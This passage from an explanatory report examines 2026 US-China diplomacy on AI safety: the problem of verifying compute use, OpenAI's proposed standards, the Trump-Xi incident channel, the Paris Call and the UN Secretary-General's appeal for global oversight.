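The first part might well fit on a page. The second is much harder, because inspectors would need access to what each country most wants to hide. They could count the chips in a known data centre and measure its electricity use, but they could not tell from this whether the chips were training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need records of what the chips were running, and a rival's inspectors could learn a lot from those. There might also be undeclared data centres.

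*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) is sceptical of Altman's optimism. American officials had wanted a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate before Xi's visit in September. After many delays, AI instead became one item in a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng on trade and other issues.

OpenAI kept pressing the idea. It released proposed international safety standards on 21 September, as Altman prepared to address the United Nations, according to Curi (2026) in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. Altman attended the state dinner for Xi that week but not the substantive talks.

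### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States also announced a regular dialogue on AI. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared a risk, but that their rivalry could hinder cooperation.

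Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety by 2 October, the day Altman gave his second *Vanity Fair* interview (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the summit. Two rivals can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on how to test their models, but Altman was asking for the tests.

Trump sounded more open to cooperation after he met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. He said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent described a more specific agreement on military decisions, which Voice of America examined in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

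| What the two sides agreed | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|
| Humans should keep control of nuclear weapons (2024) | A declaration by both countries |
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (September 2026) | An announcement by the US government |
| Some "joint guardrails" are necessary (November 2026) | Trump's remarks |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November 2026) | China's account of the talks |
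| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | Bessent's remarks |

None of these public accounts describes a shared safety test or a way to check compliance, the two things Altman asked for. The incident channel could still be a useful start. If each side reports accidents that the other later confirms, both will have some reason to believe the next report. If Washington hears about a Chinese accident only from its own spies, it will have some reason to doubt that China is using the channel as agreed.

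### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments tried to widen the effort on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

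OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the accord. Microsoft stayed out of the accord but later joined the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. The Paris Call's promise to share alerts goes further than the accord. But neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, so it does nothing about the race between them.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The appeal is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to take part.
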